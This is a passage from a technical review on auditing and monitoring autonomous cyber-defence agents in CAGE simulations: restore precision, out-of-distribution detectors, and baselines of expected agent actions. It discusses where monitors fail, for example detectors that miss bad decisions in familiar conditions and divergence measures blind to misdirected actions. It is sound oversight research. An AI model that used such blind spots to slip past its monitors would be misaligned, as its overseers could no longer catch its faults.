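The whole network has far too many possible states to tabulate, so the researchers tracked 12 machines separately. Each machine can be in only a few conditions, such as scanned by the intruder, open to the intruder with an ordinary user's rights, or under the intruder's full control. The researchers also grouped the defender's actions by type, counting all decoys as one type. They recorded every machine's true condition before each of the defender's moves, so they could match each action to its target's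 condition before and after the step. If both sides acted on the same machine in one step, the researchers couldn't tell from the record which side had caused a change.

They also tracked when each infiltration in an episode began and ended, which part of the network it affected, and how many decoys were on a machine when the intruder tried to exploit it. Both defenders usually cleared an infiltration within a step or two. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the intruder full control immediately.

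The same records showed much wasted effort. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, which work only on machines where the intruder has only user rights. Removes on such machines made up 0.26% of its actions, so only about 1 in 200 of its Removes could have achieved anything. About 65% to 70% of the two agents' Restores were on machines where a Remove would have worked without the penalty for restoring.

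Cardiffuni's score did not reflect its useless Remove actions because CAGE 2 deducts no points for them. The agent used Remove by default when it had no successful exploit to deal with. On a real network, repeatedly killing processes on healthy machines could interrupt people's work. Claypoole and colleagues point out that CAGE 2's penalties are fixed, regardless of how many users an action affects.

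The attackers also wasted effort. About 40% of their service scans were on machines they had already scanned, and 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain administrator rights were on machines where they already had them. This makes the defenders' quick recoveries less impressive than they look.

The finding about restores also depends on hindsight. The researchers could see that the intruder had only user rights, but the agent often couldn't be sure. A failed Remove would have left the intruder in place for another step, so restoring the machine may have been reasonable at the time.

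### When is a restore correct?

Precision, the share of an agent's restores that were correct, depends on what counts as correct. For the same restores in CAGE 4, KEEP's precision is 45.6% by one criterion and 71.6% by another.

The true-state criterion counts a restore as correct if an intruder was on the machine one step before the restore finished. The evidence criterion counts it as correct if the agent had received an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. Suppose an office worker sets off a false alarm on a healthy PC and the agent restores the PC 20 steps later. That restore is correct by the evidence criterion and wrong by the true-state criterion. If the agent happens to restore a machine with an undetected intruder, the restore is correct by the true-state criterion and wrong by the evidence criterion.

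Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores hit an intruder, which matters to the people whose machines it wipes. For someone judging its decisions, it also matters that KEEP had some reason to suspect the machine in 71.6% of restores. Of about 77 restores per episode, 35 hit an intruder and 55 followed an alert, so at least 20 followed an alert on a machine with no intruder. Better alerts might have prevented many of those 20.

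The evidence criterion is lenient. An alert counts as evidence until the agent cleans the machine, however old the alert is, so an agent that cleans machines slowly has more of them to restore "correctly". In runs of KEEP with a scripted supervisor, 38% of the machine-steps in the defended zones had an uncleared alert, and only 28.5% of those had an intruder. An agent that restored machines at random would therefore score about 38%. The 71.6% may also be too high, because the reconstruction sometimes counts a report of the agent's own last action as evidence.

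Audit results also depend on when the true state is recorded. Rice and colleagues first calculated KEEP's precision using the true state recorded after each step, when a successful restore had already evicted the intruder. Every successful restore therefore counted as a mistake, and the calculated precision was below 1%.

Higher precision doesn't guarantee a better score. Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that reads the simulator's true state and restores machines with an intruder on them. When an agent has no such machine in its zones, KEEP chooses the action as usual. The rule's orders are all correct when issued, but KEEP still makes 35% of the restores, so the combination's precision is 65.2%.

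| Per episode | KEEP alone | KEEP with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restores | 77 | 114 |
| Restores that hit an intruder | 35 | 74 |
| Restores that missed | 42 | 40 |
| Score relative to KEEP alone | 0 | −5.5 |

The counts in the table follow from the published rates. The 95% interval for the difference in score runs from −21.3 to 10.1, so the rule neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. It led to about 37 extra restores, which lost 36.9 points in penalties and saved 31.4 points elsewhere. On average, an extra restore therefore saved about 0.85 points and lost 1. CAGE 4's stock attacker does so little damage that evicting it more often is barely worth the penalty. Without the penalty, the rule would have been clearly ahead. (That comparison sends orders only to agents that are free. When the rule also sent orders to busy agents, the score was 333 points below KEEP's, although the simulator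 carried out exactly the same actions.)

Precision figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Counting KEEP's Remove actions as well as its Restore actions lowers its true-state precision to 33.3%. The paper on ACDZero, a later defender, reports 61% precision for its KEEP baseline but doesn't define a correct recovery. An audit report should state which actions it counts, how many there were, what counts as correct, and at what moment correctness is assessed.

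On a live network, the auditor can calculate the evidence figure from logs. The true-state figure requires a forensic examination of the restored machines, and a restore destroys much of the evidence unless somebody copies the disk first. The auditor could estimate the true-state figure by copying and examining the disks of a random sample of machines before they are restored.

### Auditing against an organisation's priorities

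Restoring a compromised machine can still be a poor choice if a more important machine needed attention. To check for this, the auditor needs a statement of what the organisation values most.

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) give an example based on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They used Cadet and colleagues' extended version of CAGE 2, which has an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server. Protecting confidentiality means defending the authentication and database servers, protecting integrity means defending the authentication and front-end servers, and protecting availability means defending all three.

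They measured how often an agent's action served the chosen priority and calculated the resilience drop, the weighted measure of harm from 0 to 1. Confidentiality had a weight of 0.6, and the other two goals had weights of 0.2 each. The table gives results for the confidentiality priority on a network of 16 machines, against an attacker that targets the three servers.

| Agent | Steps serving the priority | Reward | Resilience drop |
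|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the ordinary reward | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Trained with a large bonus for the priority | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |
| Half ordinary policy, half priority policy | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy only | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Switches to the priority policy after an attack | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |

The agent with the highest reward protected the three servers no better than an agent that did nothing. Mujtaba and colleagues designed the experiment to produce this kind of conflict between reward and protection by leaving those servers out of the ordinary reward, so the result isn't evidence that trained defenders usually neglect important machines. It does show that an audit can find neglect that the reward doesn't measure.

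The mixed policies need no retraining. At each step, the action probabilities are

(1 − α) × ordinary policy + α × priority policy,

where α is between 0 and 1. If the ordinary policy restores the database server with probability 0.02, the priority policy does so with probability 0.50, and α is 0.5, the mixture does so with probability 0.26. The switching agent sets α to 1 when it sees that an attack has affected a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. It therefore always responds at least one step late.

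Raising α from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubled the share of steps that served the priority but lowered the resilience drop only from 0.29 to 0.27. The reward became worse than that of an agent that only monitors. An auditor who reported only how often the agent followed the priority would have preferred the most obedient agent, which gained almost nothing from its extra obedience. (Some of the remaining harm comes from attacks on the front-end server, which a confidentiality priority leaves undefended.)

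### Approximating the policy by a decision tree

An auditor who wants readable rules as well as counts of actions can approximate the policy with a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an action, such as "Does the critical server show an exploit? If so, restore it." The auditor collects many observations, records the policy's action for each one and fits a tree to the results. The tree's fidelity is the share of new observations for which its action matches the policy's.

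High average fidelity can hide serious disagreements in rare cases. Suppose the auditor tests a tree on 10,000 observations, 100 of which show an exploit on the critical server. The tree agrees with the policy on only 20 of those 100 observations but on 9,850 of the other 9,900. Its overall fidelity is 98.7%, yet it wrongly predicts the agent's behaviour in four out of five of the cases that matter most. Fitting methods tend to produce such trees because getting a rare case right adds little to the average and makes the tree larger.

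An auditor can expose the problem by reporting fidelity separately for each type of machine and stage of attack. The auditor can also refit the tree with more weight on observations where a wrong action would do more harm. This usually makes the tree larger, and a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to read than the original policy.

Policies that choose actions at random are also harder to describe with a tree. KEEP is one such policy, and it is much weaker if it always takes its most likely action. A tree that predicts only that action describes the weaker version. A more faithful tree would give the probability of each action, and the auditor would measure how far these probabilities are from the policy's own.

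A tree is most useful for suggesting tests to run on the real policy. If one branch leads to restoring the critical server after a single scan, the auditor can create observations that fit the branch and see what the agent does. Explanations that score how much each input contributed to a decision are best used the same way. A high score suggests that an alert mattered, and the auditor can check this by removing the alert and seeing whether the decision changes. Neither method shows whether the alert was a good reason to act.

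### When to repeat the audit

Retraining should trigger a new audit even when the method stays the same. Mujtaba and colleagues trained separate agents for networks of different sizes, with the same bonus for protecting availability. On 16 machines, 89% of the agent's actions served that goal, and on 31 machines 87% did. On 46 machines the share fell to 6%, and the resilience drop rose from 0.02 to 0.48. Assuming that the largest version would behave like the smaller ones would have been badly wrong, even if those had been audited.

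A change to the network calls for an audit even if nobody retrains the agent, because a new server or a different alert system alters what the agent observes. A new attack method also calls for an audit. For example, when Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker, KEEP's weights did not change, but people had a new reason to check how KEEP treats machines that an intruder keeps returning to.

Auditing after a fixed time is useful because some changes go unnoticed. If an organisation replaces 5% of its machines each month, about 26% will be new after six months, even though no single month's change seemed large enough to trigger an audit.

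There is little evidence for any particular interval. Wei and colleagues kept their agent's policy fixed over successive rounds while the attacker changed. In the first five rounds, the agent mostly did better than choosing actions at random, which is a very weak baseline, but its performance declined over time. They conclude that such agents need periodic retraining but don't say how often, and their rounds don't correspond to days or months.

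The cause of the decline affects what an audit should look for. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's adaptation, but the steps needed to steal the data stayed the same, and the only change they describe is in the attacker's harmless commands. An agent that had learned to respond to commands like "chkdsk" could get worse from that change alone. Replaying old attacks with different harmless commands would test this.

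Until there is better evidence, an organisation could run the quick checks often and the full audit only after known changes and on a fixed date. Comparing file hashes takes seconds, so it can happen every day. Replaying saved observations is also quick, though it detects changes in the agent and its code rather than in the network.

### The states nobody samples

The most serious objection to policy audits is that they cover only the sampled states. In the thirteen-machine game, each machine shows one of three kinds of activity and either looks compromised or doesn't, which gives six possibilities per machine and 6¹³, or about 13 billion, possible observations. An audit of a million different observations would cover less than 0.01% of them. An agent with memory can also respond differently to the same observation depending on what came before.

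Most of those 13 billion observations will never occur, so the percentage overstates the problem. Sampling within categories also helps. If an auditor draws 300 observations at random from cases in which the critical server shows an exploit, and finds no unacceptable decisions, then the rate of unacceptable decisions in such cases is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But that figure applies only to cases like those in the sample. Runs against CAGE 4's stock attacker contain few observations of an intruder who keeps returning to the same machine, so an audit based on them could easily miss the weakness that Wrecker exposed. Adding observations from attack tests would fill that gap.

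The organisation can enforce a ban on specific actions without relying on sampling. A few lines of code between the policy and the network can block any restore of the critical server that a person hasn't approved, whatever the agent has observed. The auditor then has to check only that the code works and that the agent can't bypass it. Guaranteeing that the agent takes an action is much harder, and no such filter can ensure that it responds to an intruder in a situation that nobody tested.

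## Detecting conditions the agent was not trained for

Audits and attack tests cover only the situations their designers included. Once an agent runs on a live network, its operators also need a warning when the network no longer resembles those situations. Researchers call conditions out-of-distribution when they are unlike those the agent met in training. A detector is a separate program that scores how unusual each step is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

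For a program that labels photographs, a photograph is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training photographs. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the definition has to cover sequences as well. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish between an agent that reaches a state it rarely met in training and an agent whose environment now responds differently to its actions. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) classify anomalies by where the change occurs. Sensory anomalies, such as a faulty sensor, change only what the agent observes, while semantic anomalies change how the environment behaves.

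### Four kinds of unfamiliar conditions

A single observation can be strange, for example if all thirteen machines in the example office network show an exploit at the same step.

A transition can be unusual even when the observations before and after it are ordinary. Suppose PC 3 looks compromised in 4% of training observations. The agent restores it, but at the next step it still looks compromised. A detector that checks observations one at a time raises no alarm, because one compromised PC is common. Increasing its sensitivity would only make it flag every compromised PC. But if PC 3 looked compromised immediately after a restore in only 1 of 20,000 training cases, a detector that checks the whole transition can flag it. On a real network, the cause may be a failed restore command or malware in the "clean" image.

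Drift is a gradual change in the network, its users or its attackers, such as traffic between staff PCs growing by 1% a week.

Finally, a familiar-looking situation can have a new cause. In Du and Kiekintveld's example, an administrator's health check produces the same port scan as an intruder. The health check would be a new cause for an agent whose training included none. If the data have the same probabilities as in training, no calculation on them can reveal the new cause. The detector would need another source of information, such as the administrators' maintenance schedule.

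### How detectors calculate a score

One type of detector measures distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements vary together, gives an observation x the score

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average training observation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose a server's logins and file transfers both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, with a correlation of 0.9. An hour in which both are 2 has a score of 4.2. An hour in which logins are 2 and transfers are −2 has a score of 80, although neither number is more extreme than before.

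Another type of detector uses a model trained on transitions from normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then compares each prediction with what actually happened. A well-known version, PEDM, uses several neural networks that each produce a range of possible next states. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest of these predictions, which would be high for the failed restore. Using the closest prediction keeps the score low when the outcome is one of several normal possibilities.

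A detector can also measure disagreement among models trained on different samples of the same data. If five models give the probability of an alert on PC 3 as 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the variance is 0.0002. If they give 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.098, which suggests that the training data contained few similar cases. This score doesn't use the actual outcome, so it would miss the failed restore, where all five models would confidently predict a clean PC.

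For drift, a detector can add up small deviations over time. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, updates a total at each step:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the latest measurement, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. If a network normally has 20 alerts a day and the allowance is 2, a lasting rise to 25 adds 3 to the total each day. With a threshold of 30, the alarm comes on the eleventh day. A detector that reacts only to days with more than 35 alerts might never raise one.

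### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, and conformal prediction can set that threshold to give a known false-alarm rate. The developer calculates scores for normal data that was not used to build the detector. With 999 such scores, sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is the 990th. A new normal score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among them, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 10.

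This guarantee assumes that the old and new normal scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If normal scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If the network then changes and the average normal score rises by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 9%.

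Recalibrating on recent data brings the rate back down, but if an intruder increases activity slowly enough, that activity may become part of the recent data treated as normal.

If the agent acts once a minute, a 1% false-alarm rate per step means about 14 false alarms a day. Setting the threshold from each day's highest score would give a 1% rate per day, but this needs at least 99 days of normal data, and the network may change in that time. Calibrating by day also helps because consecutive steps on a network resemble each other and so are rarely exchangeable.

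The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed anomalies, because an anomaly can have the same scores as normal data. Prashant and colleagues still claim to guarantee a true-positive rate of 1 − δ using calibration data from the training environment alone. Their rule sets the threshold at the δ quantile of normal errors. With one model and δ = 0.05, it would catch at least 95% of anomalies if anomalies tend to produce errors at least as large as normal data do, but it would also flag 95% of normal transitions. They acknowledge that the false-positive rate is high and reduce it by requiring several models to agree. Their detector had the best overall score of the five they tested on four simulated control tasks, but this doesn't establish the guarantee.

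### Monitoring a behaviour-tree agent

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) applies transition checking to network defence in a simulation of CAGE 2. The defender is a behaviour tree, a kind of flow chart that the program works through at every step. One branch selects a strategy suited to the attacker. A learned controller then chooses between analysing the network, placing a decoy, and removing an intruder or restoring a machine. The researchers had found the tree's structure in earlier work using genetic programming, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones.

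The data for the monitor came from running the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two attackers, B-line and Meander. The runs took about 27 hours per attacker and produced a million transitions each. Every observation has 52 bits, four for each machine. A probabilistic neural network, which here works much like a lookup table, stores which observations followed each observation-action pair, and how often.

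While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the previous observation and action. It treats the new observation as familiar if the transition to it has a probability above a threshold ρ in the training data, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. An episode counts as out-of-distribution if at least one of its transitions does.

The researchers first tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes against each of the same two attackers. The conditions had not changed, so every flagged episode was a false alarm.

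| Threshold ρ | Meander episodes flagged | B-line episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a transition's probability is its share of the million stored transitions, as the formal definition suggests, a threshold ρ of 0.00001 flags any transition that occurred about ten times or fewer. Nearly every episode contains at least one such transition. Samaddar and colleagues therefore set ρ to 0 for their other experiments, so that the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in the training data.

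Samaddar and colleagues next changed the attacker's behaviour from Meander to B-line at a random step in each episode. The defender had a controller for each behaviour. They report that the monitor flagged the change at the next step. One step later, the tree restored the affected machine and switched to the B-line controller. Episodes with this restore had 0 to 2 out-of-distribution transitions, but without it the network kept moving into unfamiliar states even after the defender had changed controllers.

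In a third experiment, the B-line controller and its stored transitions were removed, which made B-line an unknown attacker. The monitor again flagged the change promptly, but episodes had many more out-of-distribution transitions because the defender had no suitable controller to switch to.

The switching results don't show whether the automatic restore kept the intruder away from the critical server, because they count unfamiliar transitions rather than points lost or machines compromised. A return to familiar transitions could also mean that the network had settled into a familiar kind of compromise. The researchers intend such a monitor to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but no experts took part in the experiment.

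B-line is also easy for a monitor trained on Meander to detect as unknown, because it goes straight for the critical server. A Meander that idles at random, like the one that defeated the Cardiff agent, might produce mostly familiar transitions with unfamiliar timing, which this monitor could miss. Adding a fourteenth machine would change the length of the observation and require new training data. All the results come from a simulator, and Samaddar and colleagues warn that the same attacker may produce different dynamics on a real testbed.

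### Disturbances that persist over time

Two sensors may both lose 10% of alerts, one by dropping them at random and the other by failing for six minutes in every hour. The second gives an intruder time to work unobserved. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests of detectors neglected such time-correlated disturbances, and they built tests that vary only the correlation.

They added random noise to simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and trained an agent to cope with it. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated:

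Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random value, and φ controls how much of the previous noise carries over. A variant carried noise over from two steps earlier. The researchers kept the noise level constant, so a detector had to notice the new pattern and not simply the arrival of noise. Some tests added the noise to the observations, others to the state of the environment, and the simplest had nothing but the noise signal.

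They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. PEDM, then the leading detector, averaged 0.51 on the noise signal alone, 0.59 with noisy observations and 0.57 with a noisy state. It checks one transition at a time, and each transition was plausible by itself.

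Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps, such as averages and correlations between steps. It scores them with isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat points that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalous. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. Another version accumulates the scores with CUSUM and is calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate per episode. It detected the change in the plain noise signal after an average of 20 to 28 steps, while PEDM with CUSUM added did not detect it within the 200-step episodes.

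DEXTER performed poorly on some tests. On the simulated robot arm, its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.56 when one-step correlated noise affected the state. On older tests with severe, abrupt changes to the pole-balancing task, DEXTER scored only 0.55 to 0.71, while PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00.

### Later detectors

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's statistics with the average over the last ten steps and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others in that period. It matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. But PEDM did much better on four of five severe disturbances to the robot arm.

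*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine disturbances to a simulated moon lander. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took 272 steps on average, out of the 334 between the start of a disturbance and the end of the episode, with episodes that had no alarm counted as 334. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and few anomalous steps exceeded it. A detector based on statistics over recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps on average.

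| Disturbance | Highest AUROC | Steps to alarm for that detector | Steps to alarm for the fastest detector | AUROC of the fastest detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 | 73 | 0.533 |
| One action has a changed effect | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one was accurate a few steps earlier. Even with the best detector, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of delayed steps would also flag 85% of normal steps. For gradual drift, the corresponding false-alarm rate is 49%. The detectors that raise fast alarms in the last two rows perform close to chance.

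Mittag and colleagues also found that a common way of evaluating detectors, comparing scores before and after a disturbance, can overstate how well they work, because scores can rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 with this method, but only 0.54 when disturbed steps were compared with undisturbed steps from the same point in an episode. The DEXTER and DEEDEE experiments used before-and-after comparisons, so this effect may have influenced their results.

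More complicated scores don't always improve detection. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of a transition with that of its reverse helps, and found no improvement.

Together, these studies suggest using several detectors, because those that catch abrupt changes well often miss slow or patterned ones. The studies used small control tasks whose states are mostly continuous numbers, such as positions and speeds. A network's alerts and machine conditions are discrete and incomplete, so the detectors' rankings may not carry over to defence agents.

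### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Agents often generalise to unfamiliar conditions, as KEEP did against most of the hand-written variants of CAGE 4's stock attacker. Arguments for these detectors often assume instead that an agent will act badly in such conditions, which is plausible because training gave it no feedback on them.

An agent can also act badly in familiar conditions. KEEP needlessly restores about 42 machines per episode against the stock attacker. A detector built from those episodes would treat these restores as normal because they are typical of its training data, so finding them requires checking the agent's decisions directly.

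Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them in unfamiliar conditions, and decides badly in 20% of the unfamiliar cases and 2% of the familiar ones. A bad decision is then ten times as likely in unfamiliar conditions, but those conditions account for only 40 of the 236 bad decisions. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would miss the other 196 bad decisions (83%), and 160 of its 200 alarms would flag good ones.

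Prashant and colleagues treat a transition that was unlikely in training as out-of-distribution, even when the agent is confident in its estimate of future reward from the resulting state. This is partly because the agent learned its estimates in the training environment, and they may no longer apply. When the transition is familiar but the estimate is uncertain, they treat the current step as normal but warn that it may lead to an unfamiliar state later.

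A tester can measure how useful a detector is by recording its scores during attack tests, where the simulator shows which decisions were bad. If high scores rarely coincide with bad decisions, the alarms will mostly waste people's time, and operators may learn to ignore them. Even when they do coincide, handing control to a fallback, such as a simpler rule set, helps only if the fallback handles the flagged cases better than the agent does. In the example, a fallback that decides badly in 30% of unfamiliar cases would raise bad decisions from 236 to 256.

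## Detecting departures from expected mitigation patterns

Besides checking an agent's inputs for unfamiliar conditions, operators can monitor its actions and raise an alarm when they stop resembling the ones it normally takes. This can reveal faults that arise in familiar conditions, such as an agent that restores twice as many machines as usual after a bad software update. It also doesn't require knowing which machines an intruder controls.

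An expected mitigation pattern is a record of what a sound agent does, detailed enough for someone to measure a departure from it. It covers which actions the agent takes, on which machines, in what order, how quickly and in response to what. For the thirteen-machine office network, part of it might read:

- The agent's actions are 70% monitor, 15% analyse, 10% remove and 5% restore.
- About four in five restores happen when a machine shows an exploit alert.
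- The agent analyses a staff PC before restoring it in 80% of cases.
- It restores an exploited server within two steps in 95% of cases.

The last two entries matter because action counts don't capture order or speed. The two CAGE 2 defenders that Claypoole and colleagues studied restored an enterprise server immediately after an intrusion. If either had started waiting three steps before doing so, its action counts might have barely changed.

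Building such a record doesn't require access to the agent's neural network. *TraceAegis* (2025) profiles language-model agents using only the order, inputs and outputs of their calls to outside tools, all of which a gateway can log. A similar gateway could log a defence agent's commands to firewalls and machines.

### Three sources for the baseline

A simulator can supply thousands of episodes with many kinds of attack, and developers can check that the agent defended well before they treat its behaviour as normal. But the resulting pattern depends on the simulated attackers and users. CAGE 4's attackers always keep a foothold, and KEEP completes about 77 restores in 500 steps. On a real network with few intrusions, a healthy agent would restore far fewer machines and seem unusually passive by comparison. The pattern also depends on episode length, and a live network has no episodes. *On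 Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* reports that the top CAGE 2 entry used more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the intruder in long ones.

A trial period on the live network records real staff, real software and real false alarms, but it may contain few attacks. If a network has ten serious intrusions a year at random times, a one-month trial has a 43% chance of containing none. The two CAGE 2 defenders did almost nothing when there was no attacker, so a baseline from a quiet month could make any proper response look like a fault. The baseline also includes any problems already present during the trial, such as an agent that habitually wipes healthy PCs or an intruder who is never detected.

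Unlike the other two sources, written playbooks describe what the security team wants. However, they rarely specify how often each action should occur, and they cover only the attacks their writers foresaw. If an agent found a better response than the playbook's, it would set off an alarm. Someone also has to translate the playbook into the agent's actions. *Cadence* (2026) describes this problem in LivePlan, a monitor that blocks coding agents from skipping phases of their work. People have to manually adjust LivePlan's mapping of actions to phases for each new agent.

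An organisation can combine the three, using simulation to learn how the agent responds to attacks, the trial to learn how often each situation arises, and the playbook to set limits. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI agents in financial institutions, also includes human review of at least 10% of the baseline examples. For a defence agent, that review could catch the habit of wiping healthy PCs before it was accepted as normal.

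### Comparing mixes of actions

A simple way to compare a day's actions with the baseline is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

where P(a) is the share of the day's actions that were of type a, and Q(a) is the share in the baseline. The divergence is zero when the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose that on one day the agent's actions are 60% monitor, 15% analyse, 10% remove and 15% restore. The shares of analyse and remove match the baseline, so they contribute nothing. The divergence is

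0.60 ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) = −0.092 + 0.165 = 0.07 nats.

Whether a divergence of 0.07 is large depends on how many actions the agent took. If actions are independent, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 3/(2n) for n actions of four types. That is about 0.001 for an agent that acts once a minute all day, but 0.075 for one that acts 20 times. In practice, an agent's consecutive actions are related, so developers should set the threshold using normal days that they left out of the baseline.

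The threshold also has to be calculated with the same sample sizes as the live comparison. In its simulations, *Recursive Governance* compared 100 recent samples of an agent's reasoning with a baseline of 500. Setting the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, 250 samples each, raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 90%, because a sample of 100 varies more than a sample of 250. The same mistake with four action types would raise the rate to about 16%.

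Another problem is that the formula ignores which machines the agent acts on. If the agent restores PC 2 every time it should restore PC 3, its mix of actions stays the same and the divergence is zero. The comparison therefore has to be conditional on circumstances:

D_C = Σ꜀ P(c) D(P(·|c) ‖ Q(·|c)).

This formula calculates a separate divergence for each circumstance c, such as whether any machine shows an exploit alert, then averages the divergences, weighted by how often each circumstance arose that day. The table gives the results of both formulas for two days. The shares of analyse and remove stay at 15% and 10% throughout.

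| | Steps with an exploit alert | Restores in those steps | Restores in other steps | Restores overall | Divergence of the mix | Conditional divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 41% | 1% | 5% | – | – |
| More attacks, same agent | 35% | 41% | 1% | 15% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Agent ignores alerts | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.08 |

The day with more attacks has the same mix that gave 0.07 nats, but the agent still responds to each circumstance as before. In the last row, the agent restores machines at its usual overall rate, but nine in ten restores happen when no machine shows an alert. Only the conditional comparison detects this fault. To catch an agent that restores PC 2 while the alert is on PC 3, the monitor would also have to count "restore the machine with the alert" and "restore another machine" as separate actions.

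Dividing the baseline by more circumstances leaves fewer examples of each. An agent might restore the critical server only twice a year, which is too rarely to estimate a normal rate, so a fixed rule would suit that action better. If an action never appears in the baseline, a single occurrence makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. A common remedy is to add a small count to every action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing the baseline and recent mixes of actions with their average, which keeps the result between 0 and ln 2.

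### Good defenders with different patterns

A baseline built from one agent's behaviour does not reliably describe another's, even on the same network. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) trained two types of CAGE 4 defender that both cut losses by 58% compared with no defence. One type acted about a third of the time, while the other, TERLA, acted only 6% to 7% of the time. TERLA agents also used the analyse and remove actions less in the last of the three mission phases, so a monitor would need a separate baseline for each phase.

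The top three CAGE 2 entries reached similar scores in different ways. One mostly analysed machines and removed intruders, while the other two relied on decoys. The organisers noticed two agents with similar shares of each action, but cautioned that nobody could conclude their strategies were alike without knowing what the agents had observed.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) compared one episode from each of two defenders. The one driven by a language model tended to analyse machines first and avoided restoring them. The researchers had left the Sleep action out of its instructions to keep it active, so its action counts partly reflect their set-up.

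Changing the reward can also change the mitigation pattern. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained defenders on a 15-machine CyberWheel network. A defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rewards for two "proactive" defenders. One earned 20 points for placing a decoy, while the other lost 5 points for either placing one or doing nothing. The model also wrote stealthy and aggressive versions of the attacker's rewards, which form part of the defender's reward during training.

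| Defender | Attacker type | Steps on which it placed a decoy | Steps before first serious harm, in 95% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stealthy | 35.1% | more than 13 |
| First | Aggressive | 39.5% | more than 12 |
| Second | Stealthy | 34.2% | more than 18 |
| Second | Aggressive | 22.4% | more than 15 |

Against the aggressive attacker type, the second defender placed far fewer decoys than the first but delayed the attacker longer. If we count only whether each step placed a decoy, the divergence between the two defenders is about 0.07 nats, as large as the divergence from tripling the share of restores in the office network. An operator who replaced the first defender with the second but kept the old baseline might therefore get an alarm even though the new defender is better.

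The attacker followed the same script for every attacker type, and only the reward values changed. The counts therefore show how training rewards shape a defender's behavior, not how one defender adapts to different attacks. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend switching defenders according to the attacker's type, but their experiment doesn't test this. The delays are also uncertain, since each comes from the worst two or three of 50 episodes.

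### Adding up small departures

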